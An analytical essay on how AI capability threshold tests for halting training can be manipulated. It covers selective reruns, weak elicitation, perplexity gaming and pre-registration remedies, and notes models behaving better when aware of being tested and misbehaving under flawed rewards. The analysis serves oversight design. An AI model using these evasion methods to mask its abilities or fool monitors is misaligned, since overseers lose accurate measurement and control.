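# Pre-registration, separation of duties, random assignment and personal sign-off in AI capability threshold tests

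## What a threshold test leaves to the tester

A halt trigger is a rule that stops or pauses the training of an AI system once a measurement shows that the system has reached a stated level of capability. Theרelevant capabilities could do great harm, such as helping a novice build a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks without human help. A threshold test is the test whose result decides whether the trigger fires. The developer is the company that trains the system. The evaluator is whoever runs the test, which may be the developer's own staff, a government institute or a hired firm.

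Such a rule stops training if the model scores above the line and lets it continue if the model scores below. Somebody still has to pick the tasks, set up the model, count the answers and announce the result, and most of those decisions leave no public trace. A discretion is a choice that the rules leave open and that can change the outcome. The people who hold it may have a large stake in the result. When OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman looked back on the company's pause in training in September 2026, they wrote that it came "at a real competitive cost", as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

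Four measures that predate AI testing could limit that discretion. Pre-registration means depositing time-stamped test instructions, and the rule for reading the results, before the test begins. Separation of duties splits the work so that no single body can complete it. Random assignment picks the evaluator by lot. Personal sign-off makes a named official accountable for the result. What each measure can achieve depends on what discretion the tester has.

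In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) proposed regulation with "red lines", predefined capability thresholds beyond which development must stop. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, some developers already name intolerable capabilities in advance in their safety frameworks and tie test results to decisions about building or releasing a model.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a simpler measure than a capability test: the computing power that goes into training, with a threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations. But computing power is no longer a reliable guide to capability. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that led the field, took less than the threshold to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's account of disclosures by the company. A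 rule about capability therefore still needs someone to test for it.

### Eight choices

Barnett and Thiergart describe the usual evaluation of an existing model in four steps: work out how the system could cause harm, design tasks that stand in for those harms, try to get the model to do the tasks, and act if it can. Each step holds several decisions. A tester meets them in roughly this order:

1. Which version of the model to test. A developer has many, from checkpoints saved during training to finished products and internal models that no customer sees. A model with safety training may refuse a weapons question that the same model would answer without it, so Barnett and Thiergart suggest that evaluators may need versions without that training.
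2. When to test. A test before the last stage of training will usually find less ability than a test after it. If tests are rare, a model can go from harmless to dangerous between two of them, and Barnett and Thiergart point out that no method exists to predict how large that gap is.
3. Which tasks to set. Nobody can let a model carry out a real attack to see whether it would work, so testers use proxy tasks. Failure on a proxy is reassuring only if the model could not do the dangerous thing some other way.
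4. How hard to elicit the model's ability. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show everything it can do, through prompts, tools, computing budget and further training. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* contains two separate forecasts for the same benchmarks, one for lightly prepared agents and one for agents with optimised prompts and tools.
5. How to score the answers. Does a half-working piece of attack code count? Does a success after a hint count? Who or what does the marking?
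6. Which runs to exclude. Software crashes, time runs out, and some answers turn up in the training data. A tester has good reasons to throw out some runs, and can find reasons to throw out others.
7. How to turn scores into a verdict. The tester can take the average or the best attempt, and can demand a margin for error or ignore one.
8. Who declares the verdict. Certification is the formal declaration that the model has or has not reached the threshold, and developers and outside evaluators already dispute findings of this kind.

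With three options at each of the first seven choices, a tester could pick from 2,187 different tests for the same legal question. One simulation covers 2,430 test specifications.

### What one choice is worth

If a trigger fires at 100 or more successes on 200 tasks, a model with a true success rate of 55% should set it off, because it solves 110 tasks on average. But the count varies by chance from run to run, with a standard deviation of about 7 (the square root of 200 × 0.55 × 0.45). Because of this variation alone, an honest tester who runs the test once will see 99 or fewer successes about 7% of the time, and the trigger won't fire when it should.

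If the tester runs the test five times and reports the lowest score, the trigger fires only when all five runs reach 100. Each run has a probability of about 0.93 of reaching 100, so five independent runs all reach it about 70% of the time, and the reported score falls below the threshold about 30% of the time. With 20 runs, it falls below the threshold about three quarters of the time. The published score would still come from a real run on the agreed tasks, so a reader who saw only that score could not tell it from an honestly reported one.

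These figures assume independent runs, but runs on the same 200 tasks are correlated. If the set contains many tasks that suit the model, every run scores higher. This correlation makes the lowest run less extreme. With a correlation of one half between runs, the lowest of five misses the threshold about 21% of the time and the lowest of 20 about 41%. If the model solves exactly the same tasks every time, rerunning gives the tester no advantage and the figure stays at 7%.

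A tester can bias the result without cheating. Someone who expects a model to fall short will respond to a surprisingly high score by looking hard for a bug, usually find one, fix it and run the test again, but will accept a low score without the same search. The bias can also favor a high score. An evaluator who wants a halt can report the highest of five runs, and a model with a true rate of 45%, which should fall below the threshold, would then be reported as crossing it about 37% of the time.

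Rerunning the test is also a fairly clumsy way to change the result. If the tester runs the test once and reports it faithfully, but puts less work into the prompts so that the success rate drops from 55% to 50%, the chance of missing the threshold rises from 7% to 47%. This is choice 4, and it raises the chance of a miss much more than five reruns would. Choice 7 can also change the result. One statistician might say that the model has reached the threshold only when the whole 95% confidence interval lies above 50%, which takes 114 successes. Another might say that safety requires a halt unless the whole interval lies below 50%, which means halting at 87 or more successes. Both rules are respectable, but the first misses a model with a 55% success rate about 69% of the time, and the second almost never does.

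A measure can remove, expose or relocate a tester's discretion. In the example, a rule that only the first run counts removes the choice among runs, provided that an outsider can tell which run came first. A duty to publish every run leaves the choice with the tester but exposes it, so others can see how it was made. A rule that a regulator picks the run relocates the choice, and whether that helps depends on the regulator.

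### The perplexity limit

In late 2026 two of the leading developers argued in public about what a common limit should measure. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at OpenAI, opened the debate on 22 November by proposing perplexity as the measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026).

A language model is first trained to predict text, a stage called pretraining. It reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The "surprise" at the token that actually comes next is −log q, where q is the probability the model assigned to that token, so a lower probability means greater surprise. The average surprise over text the model has not seen before is the log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss or pretraining loss. Perplexity is the exponential of that average. A model that assigned every correct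 token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2 and, in natural logarithms, a log-perplexity of about 0.69.

Lower perplexity is better, so a limit on it is a floor that developers promise not to go below. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the published values: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.7 but cannot say which abilities. The proposal was for "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone showing that they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One candidate milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

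Perplexity has real attractions as a threshold test. 机器之心 lists Pachocki's reasons: one number covers a broad range of abilities, it does not top out as ordinary benchmarks do, it can give warning of abilities that nobody has tested for, and a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. That stage may carry risks of its own. Perplexity also needs no clever prompting and no judge to decide whether an answer is good enough, because a computer calculates it by adding up logarithms. The tester therefore seems to be spared most of choice 4 and much of choice 5 on the list of eight.

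David Manheim, posting as Davidmanheim (2026), objected the same day in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that the companies cut text into tokens differently, and that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total surprise of 1,000 units. If one company's software (its tokenizer) cuts the passage into 1,250 tokens, the average surprise per token is 0.8. If the other's cuts it into 2,000, the average is 0.5. A common limit at 0.7 would stop only the second company.

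Three OpenAI employees, Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam, quickly answered that nobody had made a specific proposal yet and that adjusting for the difference was not hard. They are right that the adjustment is not hard, since one can divide the total by the number of characters instead of tokens, but somebody still has to write it down. Manheim had in effect already answered them by arguing that good faith on one side does not oblige the other side to explain why a rule needs adjusting to be fair. OpenAI's own series may need an adjustment too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, relays a concern that the published curve does not correct for OpenAI's change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

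The choice of text also matters. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI measured its 13 models on a fixed set of unseen material from its own codebase, and finds that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the years before. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI admits the set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out. No other company could run this test without OpenAI's private code.

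Pachocki anticipated much of this. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list four difficulties that Pachocki concedes in the proposal: companies are hard to compare, perplexity is far removed from any practical test of danger, it misses progress outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go. They think a third party could fairly easily build a shared set of texts, which would resolve the difficulty of comparing companies.

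### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, addressed the third difficulty in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the disclosure, published Anthropic's own loss curve in return, and argued that loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The first drawback is that loss does not register what reinforcement learning adds. Kaplan set the loss of each model beside its score on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, and 机器之心 give the figures:

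| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

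The two companies' losses are not comparable, because each company uses its own data and units. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. In Kaplan's words, loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

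Even the lower bound is rough. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) contains a mathematical analysis in which the model with better perplexity is not always more accurate, because perplexity depends on confidence as well as correctness.

The second drawback is that a developer can easily shift the number. 机器之心 lists the methods Kaplan names. Developers normally make smaller training adjustments toward the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss, and a developer under a limit could change that schedule. It could also add extra training goals, switch to a method that does not aim at predicting the next token, or let the format of the test texts diverge from that of the training texts. All of these can make the loss look worse while the finished model, after reinforcement learning, is just as good. Customers use the finished model, so nobody outside the developer would object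 to a worse pretraining loss. Larsen and colleagues give the cruder example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives Z a probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so its perplexity on any text containing a Z is infinite, even though the model could still be extremely capable.

Manheim thinks perplexity is still harder to game than most of the alternatives, unless a company sabotages its score on a known set of texts. A halt trigger might give a company a reason to do that.

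Kaplan's third drawback is that a cap on pretraining would push companies toward smaller base models with heavier reinforcement learning. At Anthropic, flawed reward settings in that stage have contributed to misbehaviour by models. Kaplan cites an automated audit of four recent Claude models, in which the score for misaligned behaviour falls from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan concedes that this evidence is thin, since the largest model also showed the most awareness of being tested and may have behaved better for that reason. Kaplan also acknowledges an opposing concern from OpenAI that models with stronger pretraining can do more of their thinking without writing it down, so monitors cannot read it.

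The counter-proposal keeps loss as an early warning and adds a capability index for the finished model, direct tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

### Who would hold which choice

Under the current perplexity limit, the developer makes nearly every choice. It picks the texts (choice 3), decides which to discard because they leaked into the training data (choice 6), and picks the tokenizer (part of choice 5). With a shared set of texts, whoever builds the set would make choices 3 and 6. Counting by characters would remove the tokenizer from the scoring. Both are good fixes, and OpenAI's staff are right that they are not difficult.

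Choices 1 and 2 are harder to remove. The limit applies to the model at the end of pretraining, and the developer decides when pretraining ends and what state the model is in then. Kaplan notes that a company could move ordinary text prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, after the measurement. Choice 4 also returns in another form. No one has to coax a good score out of a base model whose ability hasn't been hidden, but if a developer has hidden it, someone must train the model further to bring it out. Larsen and colleagues would have auditors do this and also read the training code and data. The discretion now lies in the training run, which far fewer people can see than the test.

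Anthropic's alternative fixes the biggest problem because it measures the finished model, but it gives most of the listed choices back to the tester. Someone must choose the benchmarks in the index (choice 3), prepare the model for them (choice 4), mark the answers (choice 5) and combine several unlike measures into one verdict (choice 7). Kaplan's own chart shows how choice 4 could affect a verdict. Anthropic tested the Claude models in their best internal configuration but the OpenAI models in their public configuration, because it has no access to OpenAI's internal set-up. If the limit were 178, Claude Fable 5.2 would be over it and GPT-6.2 Astra would be under it, but nobody can say how much of the three-point gap between them comes from the configuration.

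Kaplan seems too hopeful in arguing that a capability index is harder to game than loss. The argument is that a developer who wants a low score must either make its product worse and lose customers, or lie, which auditors can catch. But a developer can ship an excellent product and put little effort into preparing the same model for the test. Outsiders could notice this in a released model by running the benchmarks themselves, but they cannot do so for an internal model, and the most capable models are internal.

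This is why choice 8 matters so much. Larsen and colleagues observe that Pachocki names no adjudicator. Altman and Brockman backed the idea on 30 November but did not say where the first limit should lie, who would check, or what would follow a breach. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* is more specific. It sets out a plan to bring in evaluators from several independent organisations, with access comparable to that of the company's internal risk teams, to verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor key metrics. According to 机器之心, OpenAI has also committed to embedded evaluators, who would test unreleased models directly. Kaplan also links the scheme to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a company wait a set number of days after training before using a new frontier model for AI research. This would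 settle part of choice 2 by reserving time for the test.

An embedded evaluator who verifies a company's figures sees the choices the company made, while one who designs and runs the test makes those choices instead. Neither arrangement determines who declares that the model has reached the limit. That person would have to judge hard cases. For example, a model's perplexity may get worse if its developer switches from predicting one token at a time to predicting several, and Larsen and colleagues think it could be unclear whether such a change is research or evasion.

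## What a registered test protocol fixes, step by step

Deciding whether a new training goal counts as research or evasion is easier before anyone has seen a score. Pre-registration applies the same idea to the whole test. The evaluator deposits the test instructions (the protocol) and the rule for reading the results (the analysis plan) in advance, and any later departure from either is a deviation. Registration allows deviations, but readers can spot them by comparing the report with the registered documents.

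Two templates show what this involves for AI. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) provides one for behavioural experiments in which language models replace human participants. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) sets out a six-phase procedure for evaluating any kind of AI system. Neither was designed as a halt trigger, so both need some additions before a regulator could stop a company's training based on the result.

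### From draft to report

In PREP-Eval, the evaluation team drafts the plan. The team states the purpose, chooses and justifies the methods, specifies the analysis and circulates the draft for comment. For a threshold test, a regulator or an outside institute could draft the plan instead.

The next step is the pilot, a small trial run that checks whether the test works, for example whether the tasks load and whether the scoring program accepts a correct answer in an unexpected format. The templates differ on when to do this. Carro and colleagues place pilots after the deposit and ask the team to document every change that results. Vaccaro expects researchers to pilot first and then declare how much piloting they did. Britain's government testers, the AI Security Institute, finish their paperwork earliest. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes a routine in which the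 institute's staff write, review and approve the experiments, and draft reports of the results, before they begin setting up the model. They do this mainly because time is short, since a developer may be about to release the model.

The order matters more when a halt depends on the result. A pilot on the real model with the real tasks previews the score, and a tester who has seen 50 answers can guess which decision rule will give the verdict they want. The institute's order prevents this, but it also leaves the prompts untested on the model. An evaluator could mostly avoid both problems by piloting on an older model before depositing the protocol, and afterward piloting only on tasks that don't count toward the score.

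The evaluator then uploads the texts to a repository, whose operator date-stamps them. The Australian Treasury's *Preregistration and pre-analysis plans*, a guide to trials of government programmes, also describes how the registration and any analysis plan are time-stamped when they enter the registry. The texts can stay hidden for a while, which matters when they contain dangerous tasks.

A time stamp proves that a text existed on a certain day, but not that nobody had already run the test. Vaccaro therefore adds a statement by the researchers that they have not begun collecting data, and concedes that this only makes the consequences of lying more serious. Carro and colleagues have a better safeguard. If reviewers can demand even minor changes to the plan, someone who has secretly finished the study is left with runs that no longer match it. A regulator could apply this by routinely swapping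 a few tasks in every protocol. A model still in training poses a further problem, because its final version doesn't exist on the day of the deposit.

During the run, the evaluator's main duty is to keep records. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises outside evaluators in its *Best Practice* (2026) to keep full logs, including the scoring program's, and to tag each run as debugging, development or final. But the evaluator writes the tags and could relabel a disappointing final run as debugging. To prevent that, the evaluator would have to commit to each tag before the run starts, and whoever operates the servers would have to keep a separate count of runs.

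Afterwards, the evaluator lists any deviations and publishes the report beside the plan. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI research, lists its deviations in a separate section and states that the analysis otherwise follows the registered plan. Its methods section places the time stamp before the manuscript's release, which is a weaker assurance than placing it before data collection.

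Someone then has to compare the two documents. Carro and colleagues leave this to whichever stakeholders have access. That may be enough for research, but when a test result can trigger a halt, a named person has to make the comparison and have the power to declare that a deviation voids the result.

### 2,430 versions of one experiment

The templates are detailed because small choices can reverse a finding. Vaccaro demonstrated this with anchoring, a human bias in which people shift their estimates toward a number they have just seen. To test whether language models show the same bias, Vaccaro used nine models, three system prompts (standing instructions to the model), three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five estimation questions and two rules for outliers. The combinations gave 2,430 versions of one experiment.

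Each version produced an anchoring index, on which zero means the anchor had no effect and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ranged from below zero, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1.0. By choosing which versions to report, a researcher could have concluded that language models share the human bias, lack it or have the reverse. The researcher could also have made the conclusion seem robust by claiming consistent evidence across three families of models.

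That range overstates the freedom a tester has in a threshold test. It pools all nine models and all five questions, but the rule names the model, so a tester can't switch to another. With the model and the question fixed, 54 versions remain. Vaccaro also presents the simulation as an illustration and takes no position on whether the bias is real. But 54 versions still give a tester plenty of choice, and each takes seconds to run and costs pennies.

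Vaccaro argues that cheap runs make an undisclosed search easier, so registration has to provide the restraint that cost once did. This is a reply to Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes and who see little benefit in registering an experiment that anyone can run for a dollar in half a minute. Vaccaro has the better case, at least for threshold tests, because Horton's argument relies on outsiders being able to repeat the experiment, and they can't do that with a model that only its developer can use.

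### What the protocol has to contain

In the previous section's example, the trigger is 100 or more successes on 200 tasks, and a single honest run misses a model with a true success rate of 55% about 7% of the time. Each protocol field below prevents a way of changing that 7% miss rate.

The first step is to identify the model. Vaccaro asks for the exact version, because a provider can change the model behind a product name. For a model that anyone can download, the researcher also gives the checkpoint hash, a short string that a program calculates from the saved file. If one number in the file changes, so does the string. A developer can publish the hash of a secret model without revealing the model.

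The hash doesn't cover the software that runs the model, and that software can also weaken the model. The International Network warns of bugs, faulty templates and quantisation (storing the model's numbers less precisely to save memory). It advises evaluators to compare a few early scores with published ones. The only scores for an unreleased model are the developer's private ones, so the protocol should also specify the serving software and state which safeguards are active.

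The protocol records the prompts word for word, since even a change of formatting can alter a model's behaviour. It also lists the tools, describes the closed computer environment in which the model works and states whether the model keeps any memory between attempts.

The protocol next sets limits on tokens, time and retries. Suppose a model solves a task on 30% of attempts. If it gets three independent attempts and one success is enough, it solves the task 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³). "Success rate" is therefore ambiguous unless the protocol states the number of attempts and how to combine their results.

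If another language model marks the answers, Vaccaro wants the protocol to specify the model's version, its prompt and what happens if it refuses or the markers disagree. Small marking errors matter near a threshold. A marker that wrongly fails one correct answer in 20, and makes no other mistakes, lowers the measured rate from 55% to about 52%. The chance of missing the threshold then rises from 7% to about 24%. The protocol can require the marker to agree with human experts on a sample before any run counts.

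The protocol also needs a rule for scoring refusals and crashes. Suppose 20 of the 200 tasks end in a refusal or a crash, and the model solves 96 of the remaining 180. If the evaluator counts the 20 as failures, the score is 48% and training continues. If the evaluator excludes them, the score is 53% and training stops. Both rules are respectable practice. For a dangerous ability, there is also a good case for repeating refused tasks with the safeguards off.

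The stopping rule states when testing ends. To save resources, an evaluator might propose checking the score after 100 tasks and stopping there if the model has solved fewer than half. This extra check gives the model a second way to fall short by bad luck, which raises the chance of missing the 55% model from 7% to about 16%.

The decision rule states the score that activates the trigger, and for a halt trigger it should also state the error rates for missed halts and wrongful halts. A trigger score of 100 misses the 55% model 7% of the time and wrongly stops a 45% model about 9% of the time. A score of 95 would cut missed halts to about 1% but raise wrongful halts to about 26%. Vaccaro's template has a field for the decision rule. Requiring the drafter to record both error rates as well would let the public see which mistake the drafter was more willing to make.

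The last field records how many prompts the team tried in pilot runs, on which models, and whether early results shaped the plan. Vaccaro notes that a researcher who tried fifteen prompts may have done nothing wrong, but may also have registered the one that gave the desired pattern. If a threshold test has fifteen reasonable prompts whose true success rates scatter around 55% with a standard deviation of 4 points, the lowest rate will usually be near 48%. If a tester finds and registers that prompt, the model will miss the threshold about 69% of the time. A tester can lie about the pilots, as Vaccaro admits, but then has to keep the story consistent with the logs.

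### What developers report afterwards

Outsiders now learn most of what they know about dangerous-capability tests from the reports that developers publish with their models. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew up a checklist for those reports after consulting 23 experts. Its criteria apply to how benchmarks for chemical and biological weapons are reported, not to the tests themselves. Most, but not all, of the fields above have a counterpart in the checklist.

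| Field | Registered before the run | Reported afterwards under STREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, hash, serving software, safeguards | Exact version, active safeguards |
| Prompts and tools | Full text and full list | Elicitation techniques in sufficient detail |
| Token and retry budget | Limits per task | No item of its own |
| Marking | Marker's version and prompt, required agreement with humans | Marker's base model and changes to it, any comparison with other graders |
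| Refusals and crashes | Count, exclude or repeat | No item of its own |
| Number of runs | Stopping rule | Runs made, with a measure of uncertainty |
| Verdict | Decision rule and both error rates | Results that would rule the ability in or out |
| Pilot history | Prompts, models and runs tried | No item of its own |

A developer could truthfully complete the right-hand column for a run it had picked from several. The run count would reveal the selection if it included every run, but the developer can call some of them pilots, and the checklist has no item for pilots. Only one item covers the period before the test. In it, the developer states what result would have proved its conclusion wrong and whether it registered that condition in advance.

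On the other hand, the checklist covers things that a protocol can't contain, such as disagreements about what the results mean. McCaslin and colleagues also suggest that the developer leave sensitive details out of the public report and give them to an independent body, which adds its own statement. A regulator would want both the protocol and the checklist.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 published results on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting that a reader would need to repeat the test was missing. Where developers and outsiders had both reported the same test, developers had filled in none of these fields and outsiders had filled in 16.6%. Manifund's *PRML*, a funding pitch for a registration tool, adds that the preregistration field was empty for all 635 benchmarks. The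 person pitching the tool has an interest in that number, but it is consistent with the other findings.

### A weak protocol, followed exactly

Suppose a drafter fills in every field honestly but registers a small computing budget. The model would solve 55% of the tasks with a large budget, but with this one it solves an average of 47%, or 94 tasks. About 78% of the time, the count will be 99 or lower and the trigger won't fire.

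The evaluator has tested the right model once, used the registered prompts, excluded nothing and published every log. The small budget breaks no rule, so the list of deviations is empty. To get the same effect by rerunning the test and reporting the lowest score, a tester would need about 20 independent runs and would have to hide 19 of them, which would breach the registered protocol.

Registration removes the choice among runs and moves the choice of effort to whoever drafts the protocol. Because the budget is now on record, an expert can object that it looks small, but without access to the model they can't show what a larger budget would have revealed. The pilot history helps if the drafter tried a larger budget and rejected it, but a drafter who deliberately avoided trying one has nothing to disclose.

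The choice of tasks has the same weakness. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* makes the general point that registering a plan does not guarantee that the measure captures what its users care about. If the tasks are unsuitable, the verdict will be too, even when the test is registered and fully documented.

Vaccaro partly answers the objection that any single registered version is arbitrary by proposing to register a range of versions, together with the rule for combining them. For a halt trigger, the cautious rule is to count the highest score. If a protocol lists three budgets, at which the model's true success rates are 47%, 50% and 55%, and the runs are independent, all three scores fall below the line only about 2.5% of the time. The drafter still picks the largest budget, but the scores show whether performance was still climbing there, in which case even that budget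 was too small. The drawbacks are the extra computing and a higher risk of triggering a halt by luck. A model with a true rate of 45% at every budget now has three chances to cross the line, and does so about 24% of the time instead of 9%, so the drafter would have to raise the line to compensate.

### When elicitation improves faster than the plan

The main objection to registering elicitation methods in advance is that they keep improving, so a fixed plan will underestimate what the model can do. The underestimate could be large. According to the AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, research indicates that better elicitation can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Evaluators who follow a plan written in spring will miss techniques developed by autumn. If the old methods yield 47% and the new ones 55%,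 the test misses the threshold 78% of the time, as with the small budget. A reader of the registration couldn't tell whether the methods were out of date or deliberately weak.

The AI Security Institute avoids part of the problem by registering guidelines for elicitation and letting its staff tune the final prompts, set-up and settings once they have access to the model. Tuning creates the opposite problem, because a team that tunes and scores on the same tasks will overestimate the model. The International Network therefore suggests using two to five tasks for a first look, 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and the remaining 20–30% for the final score only.

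That split makes a wrong verdict more likely when the test has a hard threshold. If an evaluator keeps a quarter of the 200 tasks for the final score, the verdict rests on 50 tasks, and the chance of missing the 55% model rises from 7% to about 20%. To get back to 7%, the evaluator needs a pool of 800 tasks. The network notes that its percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of tasks is what usually matters. For a halt trigger, the drafter should set the size of the final set first and use the remaining tasks for tuning.

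Leaving the prompts open also reopens the choice that registration had closed. Three kinds of rule could limit it.

The simplest is a registered minimum effort, which sets the number of tokens per task, the days of expert work and the techniques that the team must try. Anyone can check whether the team met this minimum, and it rules out the crudest weak protocols. But it measures the amount of effort rather than the quality, so a team could meet it with forty days of poor work. There is also no agreed list of techniques to require. The AI Security Institute lists which elicitation measures evaluators should prioritise as a question that government institutes have left open. A fixed minimum also goes out of date, just as a fixed plan does.

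The rule could instead set a relative floor, requiring the evaluator to use a set-up at least as strong as the best one the developer uses for its own benchmark scores. This would stay current longer than a fixed floor without anyone having to predict future methods, because the developer has a commercial interest in improving its scores. It works only if the evaluator can see the developer's internal set-ups, and Anthropic's published comparison with OpenAI's models shows how little one company can see of another's. A developer could also keep separate teams for products and for dangerous abilities, and argue that a set-up built for office work is irrelevant to biology tests.

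The second kind of registered rule sets out how the team will adapt. Vaccaro allows staged plans with conditions written in advance. For example, the team adds 500 tokens of context if the model gets fewer than 20% of pilot items right, and switches to harder items if it gets more than 90%. A rule for elicitation might let the team try new methods but require it to keep tuning until three rounds in a row have each gained less than one percentage point, then freeze the set-up and run the final test.

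This rule is better than a floor, but it isn't hard to defeat. On 150 tuning tasks, chance alone gives a single score a standard deviation of about 4 points, so a one-point threshold can end the tuning through bad luck. A drafter can fix this with more tasks or repeated runs. The larger weakness is that the people doing the tuning decide what to try in each round, so they can satisfy the rule with three half-hearted rounds. The International Network wants evaluators to record every iteration, with the reason for the change and its effect. An adaptation rule can therefore expose weak effort, provided that a specialist from outside the team reads the record, because they will notice if the team never tried an obvious method.

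The third is a one-way exploratory run. After the registered test, evaluators may try anything they like as long as they label it exploratory. If the model then crosses the threshold, the trigger fires. Exploratory findings count for less than registered ones in ordinary research, but a genuine success here still shows that the model can do the task. A failure shows only that this attempt didn't work, so it can't cancel a trigger that the registered test has already fired.

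In the example, the weak registered test misses the threshold 78% of the time. One independent exploratory run with full effort, at a true rate of 55%, misses it 7% of the time. The chance that both miss it is only about 5%, so adding the exploratory run is a large gain.

The opposite danger is an evaluator who wants a halt and keeps exploring until a run crosses the threshold by luck. With one registered run and four exploratory runs, a 45% model has a 37% chance of a wrongful halt, the same as when the evaluator reports the highest of five. The rule can reduce this chance by requiring a confirmation run. The evaluator freezes the successful set-up and repeats it once on fresh tasks, and the trigger fires only if the model crosses again. This lowers the chance of a wrongful halt to about 11%, and the fresh tasks also deal with any set-up that fits only the old ones. However, the chance of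 missing the 55% model rises from 5% to about 10%, which is still well below 78%.

Of the three, the one-way run does most to repair a weak protocol, because it doesn't depend on the drafter's foresight or good faith. But someone has to attempt it. A developer that tests its own model has no reason to look for an ability that would stop its training, and the rule as stated doesn't require it to. Requiring at least one exploratory run wouldn't change much if the developer's own staff could comply by trying a single poor prompt. The run needs an evaluator who has full access to the model and nothing to lose if the trigger fires.

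## Evidence on whether advance registration binds

A registered plan restrains an evaluator only if the evaluator follows it. Most of the evidence on this comes from medicine and psychology, with a little from AI. It covers whether results change once people have to register, whether people follow their plans, and whether anyone notices when they don't.

### A model that does not exist yet

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, tested registration directly on AI models. They aim to reduce p-hacking, which is trying one analysis after another until one gives the desired result. Ordinary registration does little to stop this when a researcher uses a language model to take measurements, for example by labelling thousands of documents, because the model is already available and the researcher may have found a prompt that gives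 the desired result before registering it. Thomas and colleagues therefore propose registering the whole analysis and then running it on the first eligible model released afterwards.

The study used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model decides whether a person or an AI wrote each of 100 scientific peer reviews. All the reviews date from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so the true share of AI-written reviews is zero. In the other, a model reads 100 pairs of food diaries, each covering two consecutive days of one person's meals, and picks the day with fewer calories. There was no diet intervention between the two days, so the later day should have fewer calories about half the time.

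The 11 configurations differ in the prompt's wording and examples, the randomness of the model's output, and whether the model gets the items singly or in batches of ten. Some are neutral and others slant the question, for instance by describing a diet programme as promising. Thomas and colleagues ran them on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. They counted a configuration as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the later day in at least 53% of the pairs.

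Let H(m, c) be 1 if configuration c hacks model m and 0 if it does not, and let next(m, c) be the next model to come out that gives valid answers under c. Then:

mitigation rate = (number of pairs (m, c) with H(m, c) = 1 and H(next(m, c), c) = 0) ÷ (number of pairs (m, c) with H(m, c) = 1 for which next(m, c) exists)

This is the share of successful hacks that fail on the following model. It was 73.9% for the reviews (17 of 23) and 72.7% for the diaries (32 of 44). With so few cases, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 54–88% and 58–84%. Thomas and colleagues then followed their own advice and registered the experiment on 25 March 2026. Six days later, xAI released the first eligible model, Grok 4.20. Of the seven configurations that had hacked the previous model, GPT 5.4, six failed on Grok 4.20.

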